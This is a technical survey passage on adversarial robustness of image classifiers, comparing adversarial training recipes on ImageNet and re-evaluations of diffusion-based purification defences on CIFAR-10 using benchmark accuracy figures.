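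Some researchers have tried to recover clean accuracy by running an ordinary network alongside a robust one and mixing their outputs. The best known of these hybrids, MixedNUTS, has 95.19% clean and 69.71% robust accuracy. Wu and colleagues' smaller ViT, a single network, reached 95.21% clean and 71.22% robust accuracy at β = 2, so the hybrid no longer offers an advantage on these figures.

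## Adversarial training on ImageNet

The CIFAR-10 records depend on ten-step attacks, millions of synthetic images and very long training, and few laboratories have enough compute to do the same on ImageNet. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images, compared with 50,000 in CIFAR-10, and a 224×224 colour image contains 150,528 numbers, compared with 3,072 in a CIFAR-10 image. One pass through the training set therefore processes about 1,250 times as many pixel values. Researchers still solve the same min-max problem, usually with plain cross-entropy in place of TRADES, but they have changed the attack, the data augmentation, the starting weights and the network. The ImageNet figures below all use the ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, and robust accuracy means accuracy under AutoAttack except where noted.

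### Fewer attack steps

A weight update normally takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, and a ten-step attack adds 20 more passes. On ImageNet most researchers cut the attack to between one and three steps. As with single-step training on CIFAR-10, the network may then learn to resist only a weak attack.

In *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers*, Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal (2022) trained three sizes of XCiT, a transformer whose attention compares feature channels instead of image patches. After training with a one-step attack, the largest model, XCiT-L12, was slightly more accurate than the medium one under ten steps of PGD (52.22% against 51.50%) but less accurate under the first attack in AutoAttack (46.14% against 47.58%). Retraining XCiT-L12 with a two-step attack raised its robust accuracy from 43.78% to 47.60%, with 73.76% clean accuracy.

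They also checked whether AutoAttack was reliable on these transformers. FAB broke one of the images that survived both Auto-PGD attacks, and Square Attack broke none. Robust accuracy fell smoothly to about zero as they raised the perturbation budget to 16/255, as it should if the gradients are useful to the attack.

### Data augmentation and pretrained weights

Vision transformers overfit easily, so training them on ordinary images usually includes heavy data augmentation. MixUp blends two images and their labels, CutMix pastes a rectangle of one image into another, RandAugment applies random distortions, and Random Erasing blanks out a rectangle. Debenedetti and colleagues found that this recipe works badly in adversarial training. Their small XCiT trained this way had 71.68% clean accuracy but only 28.70% robust accuracy, well below the robust accuracy of an older ResNet-50.

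They then made three changes, one at a time. Raising the perturbation budget gradually from zero to 4/255 over the first ten epochs added 0.66 points of robust accuracy. Replacing the heavy augmentation with random crops, flips and colour changes added 9.42 points. Raising the weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero, from 0.05 to 0.5 added another 3.00. The final network had 72.34% clean and 41.78% robust accuracy, a gain of 13 points in robust accuracy with no loss of clean accuracy. They suggest that adversarial training is already so hard that heavy augmentation uses up the network's capacity. They also found that few-step attacks came closer to full strength on networks trained this way.

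A year later, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, showed that the advice depends on the initial weights. They started adversarial training from a classifier already trained normally on ImageNet, which let them use heavy augmentation even on small networks. The table gives clean and robust accuracy in percent after each change, with the earlier changes kept. ConvNeXt is a convolutional network redesigned along the lines of a transformer, and the networks in the table are broadly similar in size.

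| Training | ConvNeXt-T, clean | ConvNeXt-T, robust | ViT-S, clean | ViT-S, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights, light augmentation, 50 epochs | 64.0 | 37.1 | 61.5 | 31.8 |
| Pretrained weights | 69.4 | 41.6 | 66.8 | 39.1 |
| Heavy augmentation | 71.0 | 46.5 | 65.2 | 39.2 |
| 300 epochs | 72.4 | 48.6 | 69.2 | 44.0 |

Pretraining improved both clean accuracy and robustness for the ConvNeXt and the ViT. Heavy augmentation helped the ConvNeXt immediately but did almost nothing for the ViT over 50 epochs. Longer training then helped both, the ViT more than the ConvNeXt. Without pretrained weights, the ConvNeXt failed to train under heavy augmentation, as Debenedetti and colleagues had also found.

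A long enough schedule seems to serve the same purpose as pretraining. In *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023) trained Swin-S from random weights. Swin is a transformer that applies attention within small windows and merges patches in deeper layers. RandAugment and MixUp together raised its clean accuracy from 73.9% to 76.4% and its robust accuracy from 48.7% to 54.9%. Adding weight decay as well lowered robust accuracy by up to 1.7 points, whereas Debenedetti and colleagues had found that weight decay raised it when augmentation was light. Liu and colleagues think the augmentation had already stopped the overfitting that weight decay is meant to prevent.

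Pretraining on more data did not improve robustness. Liu and colleagues got 57.4% robust accuracy when they started Swin-B from weights trained on ImageNet-21K, a much larger dataset, and 57.3% from random weights, though the pretrained model converged faster. Singh and colleagues likewise found no benefit from ImageNet-21K weights over ordinary ImageNet weights. Starting a ViT-B from the weights of CLIP's image network gave 69.0% clean and 42.8% robust accuracy, compared with 74.7% and 49.7% when training from scratch.

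### Separating the backbone from the training

The effect of training choices is clearest for Swin-B, because three groups trained this same backbone. *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (Mo, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reported 74.36% clean and 38.61% robust accuracy after ten epochs with a five-step attack. Its robust accuracy was a record at the time, half a point above that of a convolutional WideResNet-50-2. A Swin-B from the EasyRobust software library, cited by Debenedetti and colleagues, reached 75.05% clean and 47.42% robust accuracy after 300 epochs with light augmentation. Liu and colleagues' version reached 76.2% and 56.2% after 300 epochs with heavy augmentation. Training choices alone therefore account for more than 17 points of robust accuracy.

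Mo and colleagues concluded that transformers do not need longer adversarial training, because doubling the schedule from 40 to 80 epochs did not help on CIFAR-10 or a ten-class subset of ImageNet. This conclusion does not hold on full ImageNet.

The backbone has a smaller effect. In the table above, ConvNeXt-T is 5.3 points more robust than ViT-S under the simplest training recipe and 4.6 points more robust under the best. Much of this difference comes from the first few layers. A ViT normally cuts the image into separate 16×16 patches and turns each into a vector in one step. Singh and colleagues replaced that step with four small overlapping convolutions, called a ConvStem. With the best recipe, this change raised robust accuracy from 44.0% to 48.1% for ViT-S but only from 48.6% to 49.5% for ConvNeXt-T, narrowing the gap to 1.4 points. The ConvStem also helped against attacks not used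 in training. Under the simplest recipe, it raised ConvNeXt-T's accuracy against an ℓ2 attack from 28.9% to 40.2%.

Comparisons with older networks are harder to interpret because both the architecture and the training recipe differ. Debenedetti and colleagues' baseline is a ResNet-50 that Bai, Mei and colleagues trained in 2021 with GELU, a smooth activation function. It has 67.38% clean and 35.51% robust accuracy. The best ConvNeXt-T has about the same number of parameters and is 14 points more robust, but its training recipe is also much better. Liu and colleagues' results have the same problem. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) notes that their ResNet-101 had a shorter schedule and a different optimiser, while their ViT-B, ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L had 300 epochs and stronger augmentation. Nobody seems to have trained a ResNet with the full modern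 recipe at this scale, so it is unclear how much of its deficit comes from the architecture.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, list the larger models of Singh and Liu with AutoAttack figures on RobustBench's 5,000 images. Together with the earlier models they give this progression, in percent:

| Model | Work | Clean | Robust | Boundary error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
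| ResNet-50 with GELU | Bai, Mei and colleagues | 67.38 | 35.51 | 31.87 |
| Swin-B | Mo and colleagues | 74.36 | 38.61 | 35.75 |
| XCiT-L12 | Debenedetti and colleagues | 73.76 | 47.60 | 26.16 |
| Swin-B | Liu and colleagues | 76.2 | 56.2 | 20.0 |
| ConvNeXt-L with ConvStem | Singh and colleagues | 77.0 | 57.7 | 19.3 |
| ConvNeXt-L | Liu and colleagues | 78.0 | 58.5 | 19.5 |
| Swin-L | Liu and colleagues | 78.9 | 59.6 | 19.3 |

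Liu and colleagues' own paper reports higher figures for Swin-L, 79.7% clean and 62.3% robust accuracy. They attacked only 1,000 random validation images, so the 95% interval around the robust figure is about three points either way and includes 59.6%. Their sample was also slightly easier than the full set of 50,000 images, on which the same network has 78.7% clean accuracy. The lower figures are better to use.

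Singh and colleagues' ConvNeXt-L reaches 78.2% clean and 59.4% robust accuracy when tested on images at 320×320 instead of 224×224, without any further training. They found this surprising, because more pixels give the attacker more values to change under the same 4/255 budget. The extra detail apparently helps the classifier more than it helps the attacker. The choice of resolution can therefore affect accuracy as much as the choice between two of the best backbones.

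### Adding to a finished model

Two methods from 2024 try to improve a robust ImageNet classifier without retraining it. MixedNUTS combines a robust network with an ordinary, more accurate one. For each image it converts the scores of both into probabilities and takes a weighted average, with weight α on the robust network and 1−α on the accurate one:

$$p(x) = (1-\alpha)\,p_{\text{acc}}(x) + \alpha\,p_{\text{rob}}(x)$$

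An attack can make the accurate network assign almost 100% probability to a wrong class. The weighted average of the two networks' probabilities is still highest for the right class if the robust network's probability for that class exceeds its probability for any other class by more than (1−α)/α, where α is the robust network's weight. When α is 0.6, this margin is 0.67. Suppose an attack makes the accurate network give 100% to dog for an image of a cat, while the robust network gives 90% to cat and 5% to dog. The average is then 54% for cat and 43% for dog. Averaging can also correct the robust network's mistakes on clean images. If the robust network gives 50% to dog and 40% to cat, and the accurate network gives 95% to cat and 3% to dog, the average is 62% for cat and 31% for dog.

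The method relies on the robust network being confident when it is right and unsure when it is wrong, even under attack. Robust networks tend to behave this way, and MixedNUTS amplifies the tendency by passing their scores through a nonlinear function whose three parameters are set by search instead of training.

On ImageNet, MixedNUTS has 81.5% clean and 58.6% robust accuracy. Its robust component is the Swin-L of Liu and colleagues. Compared with that model alone, MixedNUTS gains 2.6 points of clean accuracy and loses one point of robust accuracy. This is a better trade-off than most, but every image has to pass through two large networks. Standard attacks can be weaker against the mixture because they have to mislead both networks together, so its developers tested it with attacks designed for it. Its clean accuracy matches the highest among the 30 ImageNet models in Bunzel's comparison,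 81.48%. Bunzel credits that figure to a ConvNeXt-B of Singh and colleagues, which is probably a labelling error, since Wang, Li and colleagues report 75.2% for that model.

MeanSparse changes the inside of a single robust network. It measures the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each feature channel on training images, then inserts this operation in front of the activation functions:

$$\hat a = \begin{cases}\mu & \text{if } |a-\mu|\le T\sigma\\ a & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

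If a channel has a mean of 0.50 and the threshold Tσ is 0.05, a value of 0.53 becomes 0.50, but a value of 0.70 stays the same. Values near the mean carry little information about the class, but an attacker can combine many small changes to them. Removing these values hardly reduces clean accuracy. Increasing T blocks more of the attack but eventually removes features that the classifier needs.

MeanSparse raises the robust accuracy of Liu and colleagues' ConvNeXt-L from 58.5% to 59.6% and leaves its clean accuracy at 78.0%. It raises the Swin-L's robust accuracy from 59.6% to 62.1%, the top AutoAttack score on the ImageNet leaderboard, while clean accuracy falls from 78.9% to 78.8%. The robust gains are doubtful because the MeanSparse operation is flat near the mean, so its gradient there is zero, and BPDA was designed to get around such steps. On CIFAR-10, a BPDA attack removed the whole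 gain from MeanSparse. Until someone publishes the same test on ImageNet, 59.6% is the safer estimate of the Swin-L's robust accuracy, with or without MeanSparse.

### Web-scale training

Wang, Li and colleagues instead made everything larger. Their best model is a ViT-g/14, a transformer with about one billion parameters that cuts images into 14-pixel patches. It has 83.9% clean and 71.0% robust accuracy, which is 5.0 and 11.4 points above the Swin-L. Its boundary error is 12.9 points, compared with 19.3 for the Swin-L. AutoAttack is a good test for ordinary deterministic transformers like this one.

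Most of its training images came from DataComp-1B, a collection of about 1.3 billion captioned images from the web. The images have no class labels, so Wang, Li and colleagues trained the network to match images with their captions, as CLIP does, and used the same loss to generate the attacks. The text network came from earlier CLIP training and stayed fixed. A larger text network made no difference.

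To keep the computation manageable, they split the training into stages. They trained the ViT-g/14 first on 5.12 billion images shrunk to 84×84 with a two-step attack, then on 38.4 million images at 224×224 (about 30 passes through ImageNet) with a three-step attack, and finally on 6.4 million at 336×336. In tests on a smaller ViT-B/16, pretraining at 112×112 cut the computation by three quarters and lowered clean accuracy by only 2.5 points and accuracy under 20-step PGD by only 2.0 points. The short second stage was essential, adding 13.2 points of PGD accuracy. Using one attack step instead of three in the first stage did not change the final PGD accuracy.

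The whole run took 6.3×10²⁰ operations by their count, about 12 times as many as the Swin-L. They estimate that training at full resolution with strong attacks throughout would have taken about 20 times more. Their totals match a formula that multiplies the number of images by the operations in one forward pass and by the number of attack steps plus one. This formula leaves out backward passes, so the true number of operations is several times higher, but the ratio between models should be about right.

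The next table shows where the gains came from. It gives accuracy under 20 steps of PGD, a weaker attack than AutoAttack, and computation in units of 10¹⁹ operations.

| Model | Added data | Images in first stage | Computation | Clean (%) | PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | none | 256 million | 0.5 | 73.0 | 52.5 |
| ViT-L/16 | none | 256 million | 1.7 | 74.8 | 54.7 |
| ViT-H/14 | none | 256 million | 5.7 | 76.5 | 54.9 |
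| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21K | 256 million | 1.7 | 75.8 | 56.1 |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21K | 789 million | 3.4 | 77.2 | 58.3 |
| ViT-H/14 | ImageNet-21K | 789 million | 8.1 | 79.0 | 60.5 |
| ViT-L/16 | LAION-400M | 2.56 billion | 8.8 | 80.5 | 62.2 |
| ViT-H/14 | DataComp-1B | 5.12 billion | 38.6 | 83.3 | 68.2 |

On ImageNet alone, moving from ViT-L to ViT-H tripled the computation and added 0.2 points of PGD accuracy. The same move with ImageNet-21K added 2.2 points, so the larger network helped substantially only with more varied training images. Switching the ViT-L from ImageNet to ImageNet-21K added 1.4 points with no extra computation, the only comparison that isolates the effect of more varied data. Processing about three times as many images during training then added another 2.2 points.

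The largest gain is between the two ViT-H rows with added data. Moving from ImageNet-21K to DataComp-1B, with 6.5 times as many training images, added 7.7 points of PGD accuracy and 4.3 points of clean accuracy to the same network. The experiment does not separate the effect of more varied images from that of longer training. Replacing the final ViT-H/14 with the ViT-g/14 raised AutoAttack accuracy from 69.8% to 71.0% and left clean accuracy at 83.9%, using 1.6 times the computation. Most of the record result therefore comes from data and training length, and a small part from the larger, billion-parameter network.

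The ViT-H/14 has 69.8% accuracy under AutoAttack with the 336×336 stage and 68.2% under the weaker PGD test without it, so the higher resolution probably also raised robust accuracy by at least 1.5 percentage points.

The best backbone also depends on the amount of data. Trained on ImageNet alone, a ConvNeXt-B had 54.2% PGD accuracy and a ViT-B had 52.5%. With LAION-400M, a ViT-L had 62.2% and a ConvNeXt-L had 58.5%, and the ViT-L's clean accuracy was 2.6 points higher. The earlier ranking of backbones may therefore hold only for training on ImageNet's 1.28 million images. Wang, Li and colleagues could not include Swin in the comparison because its attention windows do not fit the shrunken images.

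RobustBench had not ranked this model as of July 2026, so its robust accuracy is self-reported. Anyone can check it using the ViT-H and ViT-g weights and the AutoAttack scripts in UCSC-VLAA's code repository, *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*.

### Work since 2024

The ImageNet leaderboard has changed little since then. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* covers the 24 highest-ranked ImageNet models as of February 2025. Four of them were Liu and colleagues' ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L and the smaller versions of those two networks. Three more, presumably MixedNUTS and the two MeanSparse models, were built on their weights. Seven of the 24 therefore go back to a single 2023 training recipe.

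Newer methods have mostly been tested on smaller networks. *Generalist++* (2025) trains one copy of a network on ordinary images and another on attacked ones, and periodically combines their weights. On a ResNet-50 it raised clean accuracy from 64.02% to 65.48% and robust accuracy by 0.92 points, using a three-step attack. Its clean accuracy is still below that of the 2021 ResNet-50 and about 18 points below that of the ViT-g/14.

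Adversarial training still substantially reduces clean accuracy. Debenedetti and colleagues trained their three XCiT sizes with and without it, and the robust versions were 7.7 to 8.9 points less accurate on clean images. Across the 30 ImageNet models on the leaderboard, Bunzel found an average gap of 8.5 points to ordinary networks with the same architecture, close to the 7.9 points for exact matches on CIFAR-10. Bunzel took the ordinary networks' accuracies from the original training recipes rather than later, improved ones, so the gap to a well-trained ordinary network is probably larger. The best ordinary classifier in the comparison has 91.0% accuracy, which is 13.1 points above the average of the ten most robust leaderboard models and 7.1 points above the ViT-g/14.

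## Diffusion purification on CIFAR-10 and its re-evaluation

Purification changes the image and leaves the classifier as it is, so a defender can put it in front of a network that has had only ordinary training. Most later work starts from DiffPure, which Nie, Guo and colleagues published in 2022. They reported 70.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 (quoted in Liu and Wei, 2025, *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*), compared with about 66% for the best adversarially trained networks of the time. Stronger attacks have since reduced DiffPure's robust accuracy to between 42% and 47%, and to 24% or less if the attacker knows the random noise in advance. The perturbation budget below is 8/255 under ℓ∞ unless stated otherwise.

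### How DiffPure classifies an image

DiffPure first adds noise to every incoming image, attacked or not. On CIFAR-10 it adds noise up to step 100 of the diffusion model's 1,000 forward steps. With the usual noise schedule, the image keeps about 95% of its contrast, and the noise on each pixel value is typically about 40 brightness levels, compared with the attacker's maximum change of 8.

The diffusion model then removes the noise in 100 small steps. At step t, the network's noise estimate ε_θ gives a guess at the clean image, and the sampler mixes that guess with slightly less noise than before:

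$$\hat x_0=\frac{x_t-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

$$x_{t-1}=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\,\hat x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}-\sigma_t^2}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)+\sigma_t z$$

The last term adds fresh random noise z, scaled by σ_t. The standard sampler, DDPM, uses a moderate amount. DDIM sets σ_t to zero, so only the noise added at the start is random. With either sampler, purifying the same image again gives a somewhat different picture, and sometimes a different label.

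After DiffPure purifies an image, an ordinary classifier labels it. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) used RobustBench's WideResNet-28-10 with ordinary training, which has 94.78% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. Adding DiffPure lowers its clean accuracy to 90.07%.

Nie and colleagues justified the method with a theorem that the distribution of noised attacked images approaches that of noised clean images as the noise grows. The denoiser should therefore produce similar images from both. Because the theorem is about distributions, it does not guarantee that an individual image keeps its original content.

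### The noise level as a trade-off

The number of forward steps controls a purifier's trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness, as β does in TRADES, but a defender can change it without retraining. *Robust Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Lin, Tao and colleagues, 2024) points out that when the noise has destroyed too much of the picture, the denoiser can still produce a sharp, plausible image of something else.

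Lee and Kim varied the noise from 30 to 300 forward steps, with five denoising steps in both the defence and the attack. Clean accuracy fell as the noise increased, while robust accuracy rose until about 200 steps and then fell. Beyond that point the purifier removes so much of the image's content that the classifier fails with or without an attack.

*ADBM* (2024), which proposes a rival purifier, gives figures for DiffPure over part of this range, in percent:

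| Forward steps | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 92.38 | 42.16 |
| 110 | 91.21 | 43.75 |
| 120 | 91.01 | 44.53 |
| 130 | 89.84 | 47.85 |
| 140 | 89.45 | 48.43 |
| 150 | 87.89 | 49.02 |

Adding fifty steps lowers clean accuracy by 4.5 points and raises robust accuracy by 6.9 points. Most of the figures correspond to whole numbers of images out of 512, so differences of a point or two between neighbouring rows may be due to chance, but the trend in both columns is steady.

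Lee and Kim point out that the noise level cannot be properly validated because diffusion models are trained without attacked images. A defender can only tune it against available attacks, and the attacks that researchers first used on purifiers were far too weak.

### The re-evaluation

Lee and Kim attacked DiffPure and two other purifiers on 512 CIFAR-10 test images, using 200 PGD steps and averaging gradients over 20 random draws (EOT) at each step. They repeated each test five times. The spread they report, 1.44 points for DiffPure, reflects the randomness of the defence on the same 512 images and excludes sampling error, which is about four points either way.

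Their main change was in how they computed the gradient. Backpropagation through all 100 denoising steps needs too much memory, since a 40 GB chip could hold only 20 steps. Nie and colleagues had avoided this problem with the adjoint method, which treats denoising as a differential equation. A second equation, solved in the opposite direction, carries the gradient back to the input and recomputes the intermediate images along the way, so they don't need to be stored. The method is exact in theory, but in practice the solver takes steps of finite size, so the recomputed images can drift from the real ones. The resulting gradient is then for a slightly different purifier.

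Lee and Kim instead generated the attack on a surrogate process, a version of DiffPure that removes the same total noise in 20 larger denoising steps. They computed gradients with ordinary backpropagation and tested the resulting images on the full 100-step defence. Robust accuracy under PGD was 46.84%, compared with 74.38% when the attack used adjoint gradients.

A further test makes it unlikely that the drop came from differences between the surrogate and the real defence rather than from the gradient method. The test used a version of DiffPure that adds no fresh noise while denoising and takes only ten steps, few enough for backpropagation through the whole defence. Robust accuracy was 70.47% with the adjoint method and 35.96% with the exact gradient, and only the gradient computation differed. A four-step surrogate came within half a percentage point of the exact result.

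The surrogate's length matters more for the standard, random DiffPure. Robust accuracy was 62.93% with a four-step surrogate, 50.12% with ten steps and 46.84% with 20. It was still falling at 20 steps, the longest surrogate that would fit in memory, so 46.84% was probably too high as well. *ADBM* criticises the surrogate for not giving the full gradient and reports 42.16% at the same noise level. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) describes attacks with exact gradients and also reports that DiffPure does worse than claimed.

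The choice of attack made almost as much difference as the gradient. The table gives Lee and Kim's results in percent.

| Defence | Clean | BPDA | AutoAttack | PGD with EOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | 85.66 | 66.91 | 59.53 | 33.48 |
| DiffPure | 90.07 | 81.45 | 63.60 | 46.84 |
| GDMP | 89.96 | 75.59 | not given | 24.06 |

ADP, a 2021 purifier by Yoon, Hwang and Lee, adds noise and then takes up to eight steps towards images that are more probable under a learned model. With so few steps, computing its full gradient was always feasible, but the original evaluation treated BPDA as the strongest adaptive white-box attack.

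AutoAttack, the standard test for adversarially trained networks, was 17 points weaker than PGD on DiffPure and 26 points weaker on ADP. Part of the difference may come from the number of iterations, 100 for AutoAttack and 200 for PGD. *DiffAttack* (2023) gives three other reasons why AutoAttack fails on purifiers: vanishing or exploding gradients, memory cost, and randomness. Randomness probably matters a lot, because Auto-PGD shrinks its step when the loss stops improving, and a random defence makes that check noisy. Lee and Kim found that the gap between the two attacks grows as the purifier adds more noise, which fits this explanation.

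BPDA was the least effective attack. It usually approximates the defence with the identity function, which works for rounding, but a diffusion purifier changes the image far more than the attacker does. Liu and Wei measured an ℓ2 distance from the original image of 1.08 for attacked images and 3.64 for the same images after purification.

### Guidance that helps the attacker

GDMP, another 2022 purifier, adds guidance, which pulls the picture towards the incoming image during denoising to preserve content. It adds and removes noise four times, with 36 forward steps each time. Lee and Kim tested it without guidance and with guidance that measured closeness to the incoming image by either mean squared error, which GDMP uses, or structural similarity, which compares local patterns.

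| Guidance | Clean (%) | BPDA (%) | PGD with EOT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.70 | 75.23 | 38.44 |
| Mean squared error | 89.96 | 75.59 | 24.06 |
| Structural similarity | 93.75 | 74.02 | 6.88 |

Guidance raises clean accuracy by up to six points but lowers robust accuracy by over 30. The noise level involves the same trade-off, since a purifier that stays closer to the incoming image also keeps more of the attack. The three BPDA figures are within two points of each other, so anyone tuning GDMP with BPDA would wrongly conclude that guidance does not reduce robustness. *NADD* (2026) objects that GDMP's evaluation masks the diffusion model's gradients, an unrealistic assumption for a white-box attacker.

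Lee and Kim recommended PGD with EOT, using the full gradient where possible and a surrogate where memory runs out. Later papers on purifiers, including *NADD* and *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025), have largely followed this recommendation. Most still test 512 images because the evaluation is slow. Lee and Kim estimated that one such evaluation with 30 passes through the diffusion model in each gradient takes almost ten days on an Nvidia A100.

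### Smaller budgets and a better purifier

DiffPure held up far better under the ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Its robust accuracy was 79.45% under PGD with EOT, only about two points below the 81.70% it scored under AutoAttack. One reason is that the budget is smaller. Moving all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 changes it by an ℓ2 distance of 1.74, more than three times 0.5. With an ℓ2 budget of 1, DiffPure's robust accuracy was 60.8% in ADBM's evaluation, a figure that *PurSAMERE* (Hoang, Krumscheid and colleagues, 2026) reproduces.

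Lee and Kim also built a better purifier by tuning it against the stronger attack. It adds and removes noise in eight rounds, the first four with 30 forward steps each, the next two with 50 and the last two with 125. It repeats this process ten times with different noise and combines the predictions. The table gives percentages for this purifier, DiffPure and the best adversarially trained network of the same size in their comparison. "PGD" includes EOT for the purifiers.

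| Budget | Defence | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | Gowal and colleagues, 2021 | 87.51 | 66.01 | 63.38 |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | DiffPure | 90.07 | 46.84 | 63.60 |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | Improved purifier | 90.16 | 55.82 | 70.47 |
| ℓ2, 0.5 | Rebuffi and colleagues, extra data | 91.79 | 85.05 | 78.80 |
| ℓ2, 0.5 | DiffPure | 91.41 | 79.45 | 81.70 |
| ℓ2, 0.5 | Improved purifier | 90.16 | 83.59 | 86.48 |

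Each defence should be judged by the lower of its robust accuracy figures. By that measure, the improved purifier scores nine points higher than DiffPure under ℓ∞ attacks, but 7.6 points lower than the adversarially trained network and about 19 lower than the best vision transformer. If AutoAttack were the only attack used, the purifier would be ahead of the network of its own size. Under ℓ2 attacks it is ahead by 4.8 points even on the lower figure. The paper does not address this result when it concludes that purification is worse than adversarial training.

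The 55.82% figure is less reliable than the one for DiffPure. One purification run takes 470 denoising steps, and a single classification takes 4,700 passes through the diffusion model. The strongest of the six surrogates Lee and Kim tried has only seven denoising steps. Robust accuracy for DiffPure was 16 points too high when the surrogate used four steps in place of DiffPure's 100, so a full-gradient attack would probably lower the improved purifier's figure substantially.

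The improved purifier kept 89.38% accuracy, almost its clean accuracy, under Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients. As with the model of Pang and colleagues, the failure of such a search is not evidence of robustness.

### What survives when the attacker knows the noise

Liu and Wei found that the purified image is more than three times as far from the original as the attacked image is. It also looks less like the original by the structural similarity index, a perceptual measure, scoring 0.796 compared with 0.965 for the attacked image. They therefore reject Nie and colleagues' account, in which a purifier resists an attack by returning the image to its original state.

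They then separated the effect of the noise from the effect of the attack. When they purified one image repeatedly with different random draws, the results lay a typical distance of 3.28 from their centre. When they fixed the draw and purified many slightly altered copies of the image, the copies started 1.00 from their centre and ended 0.24 from it. With fixed noise, the purifier therefore moves all the copies to a new place, determined by the random draw, and brings them closer together. Measured as variance, the draw has about 170 times as much influence on the result as small changes to the image.

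Fixing the draw also makes a much stronger attack possible. The attacker uses the same noise that the defence will use at test time, so the purifier becomes a deterministic function. Liu and Wei tested a DDPM purifier with 100 forward steps and 86.0% clean accuracy. Its robust accuracy was 71.9% under plain PGD, 59.3% with EOT and 23.7% with the draw fixed. Their EOT attack was evidently weaker than Lee and Kim's, which had already reduced a similar purifier to 46.84%. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* reports 16.8% robust accuracy in a similar test.

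The 23.7% is still well above the zero of an undefended classifier, and Liu and Wei attribute it to the squeezing. They define the compression rate as the size of a change after purification divided by its size before, with the noise held fixed:

$$\mathrm{CR}=\frac{\lVert f_\xi(x_0+\eta)-f_\xi(x_0)\rVert}{\lVert\eta\rVert}$$

Here f_ξ is the purifier with random draw ξ, x₀ is the clean image and η is a small change to it. A rate of 0.231 means that a change keeps about 23% of its length after purification. If that rate applied to an attack with a budget of 8 brightness levels, the change reaching the classifier would be equivalent to fewer than 2 levels, and even an ordinary network classifies some images correctly under an attack of that size.

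The next table gives the compression rate and the robust accuracy with fixed noise, first for the usual purifier and then for a variant that skips the initial noise and only runs the denoising steps.

| Forward steps | Usual: rate | Usual: robust (%) | Denoising only: rate | Denoising only: robust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.552 | 0.1 | 0.461 | 0.6 |
| 20 | 0.420 | 1.0 | 0.355 | 3.5 |
| 50 | 0.299 | 8.6 | 0.248 | 18.5 |
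| 100 | 0.231 | 23.7 | 0.195 | 34.9 |
| 150 | 0.201 | 35.3 | 0.177 | 43.0 |

Robust accuracy rises as the rate falls, and the two purifiers lie on the same curve. Liu and Wei also predicted robust accuracy without attacking the purifier. They found the smallest attack that fools the ordinary classifier on each image, then counted the images that would survive the compressed budget. At 100 steps, they predicted 26.0% for the usual purifier and 40.9% for denoising only, while the measured values were 23.7% and 34.9%.

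When the attacker knows the random draw, the purifier without DiffPure's initial noise has higher robust accuracy than DiffPure at every setting. The initial noise therefore does not seem to be what protects the image from such an attacker. The protection comes from the denoiser, which pushes images back towards those it saw in training. It shrinks changes that make an image look unnatural, but mostly preserves changes that turn it into another natural-looking image.

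This may also explain why purification does not combine well with adversarial training. Lee and Kim put a diffusion purifier in front of a network trained with TRADES, and its accuracy under PGD fell from 55.32% without purification to 54.02% at 100 forward steps and 51.52% at 200. For a stronger network from Gowal and colleagues, it fell from 69.03% to 58.24% and 52.97% at the same step counts. Perhaps a robust network already ignores most of the unnatural changes that a purifier removes, so that purification only damages the image content.

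### Randomness the attacker cannot predict

Is an attacker who knows the noise a fair test? A defender can draw the noise after the image arrives, from a source that nobody can predict. The white-box attacker of the usual threat model knows the classifier, the diffusion model and the algorithm, but not the outcome of a future random draw. Let a(δ, ξ) be 1 if the defence classifies the image correctly after change δ with draw ξ, and 0 otherwise. Then

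$$\mathbb{E}_\xi\Big[\min_\delta a(\delta,\xi)\Big]\;\le\;\min_\delta\,\mathbb{E}_\xi\big[a(\delta,\xi)\big]$$

On the left, the attacker picks a new change for each draw, as in the fixed-noise tests. On the right, one change has to work against all draws, as it must for a real attacker. The fixed-noise result therefore understates the robustness of a defence with secure randomness, while the EOT result overstates it because the search for the best single change is imperfect. DiffPure's robust accuracy against a perfect attacker who does not know the noise probably lies between 17% and 42%, although the two figures come from slightly different purifiers.

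Liu and Wei attribute the whole difference to gradient masking. They found that an attack made for one fixed draw left 77.4% accuracy when tested with another, only about eight points below clean accuracy. The best changes for two different draws had a correlation of 0.08, and averaging gradients with EOT raised the correlation with the best change for a given draw only to 0.17. They predict that EOT with many more samples would align better and lower robust accuracy further. That seems likely, but it might not close the gap completely. If the changes that fool different draws point in different directions, no single change can fool them all, and part of the benefit is real. Their data include no attack with a correlation between 0.2 and 1, so how much of it is real remains unclear.

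In *Random Sampling for Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2024) deliberately add randomness by replacing all the leftover noise at each denoising step with a fresh draw. This is equivalent to setting σ_t to its maximum in DiffPure's denoising formula. As they increased the share of fresh noise from zero to one, robust accuracy under PGD with EOT kept rising, and they conclude that randomness is almost proportional to robustness. However, the same curve would appear if more randomness merely made the gradient harder to estimate, and testing with PGD and 20 EOT draws cannot distinguish the two explanations.

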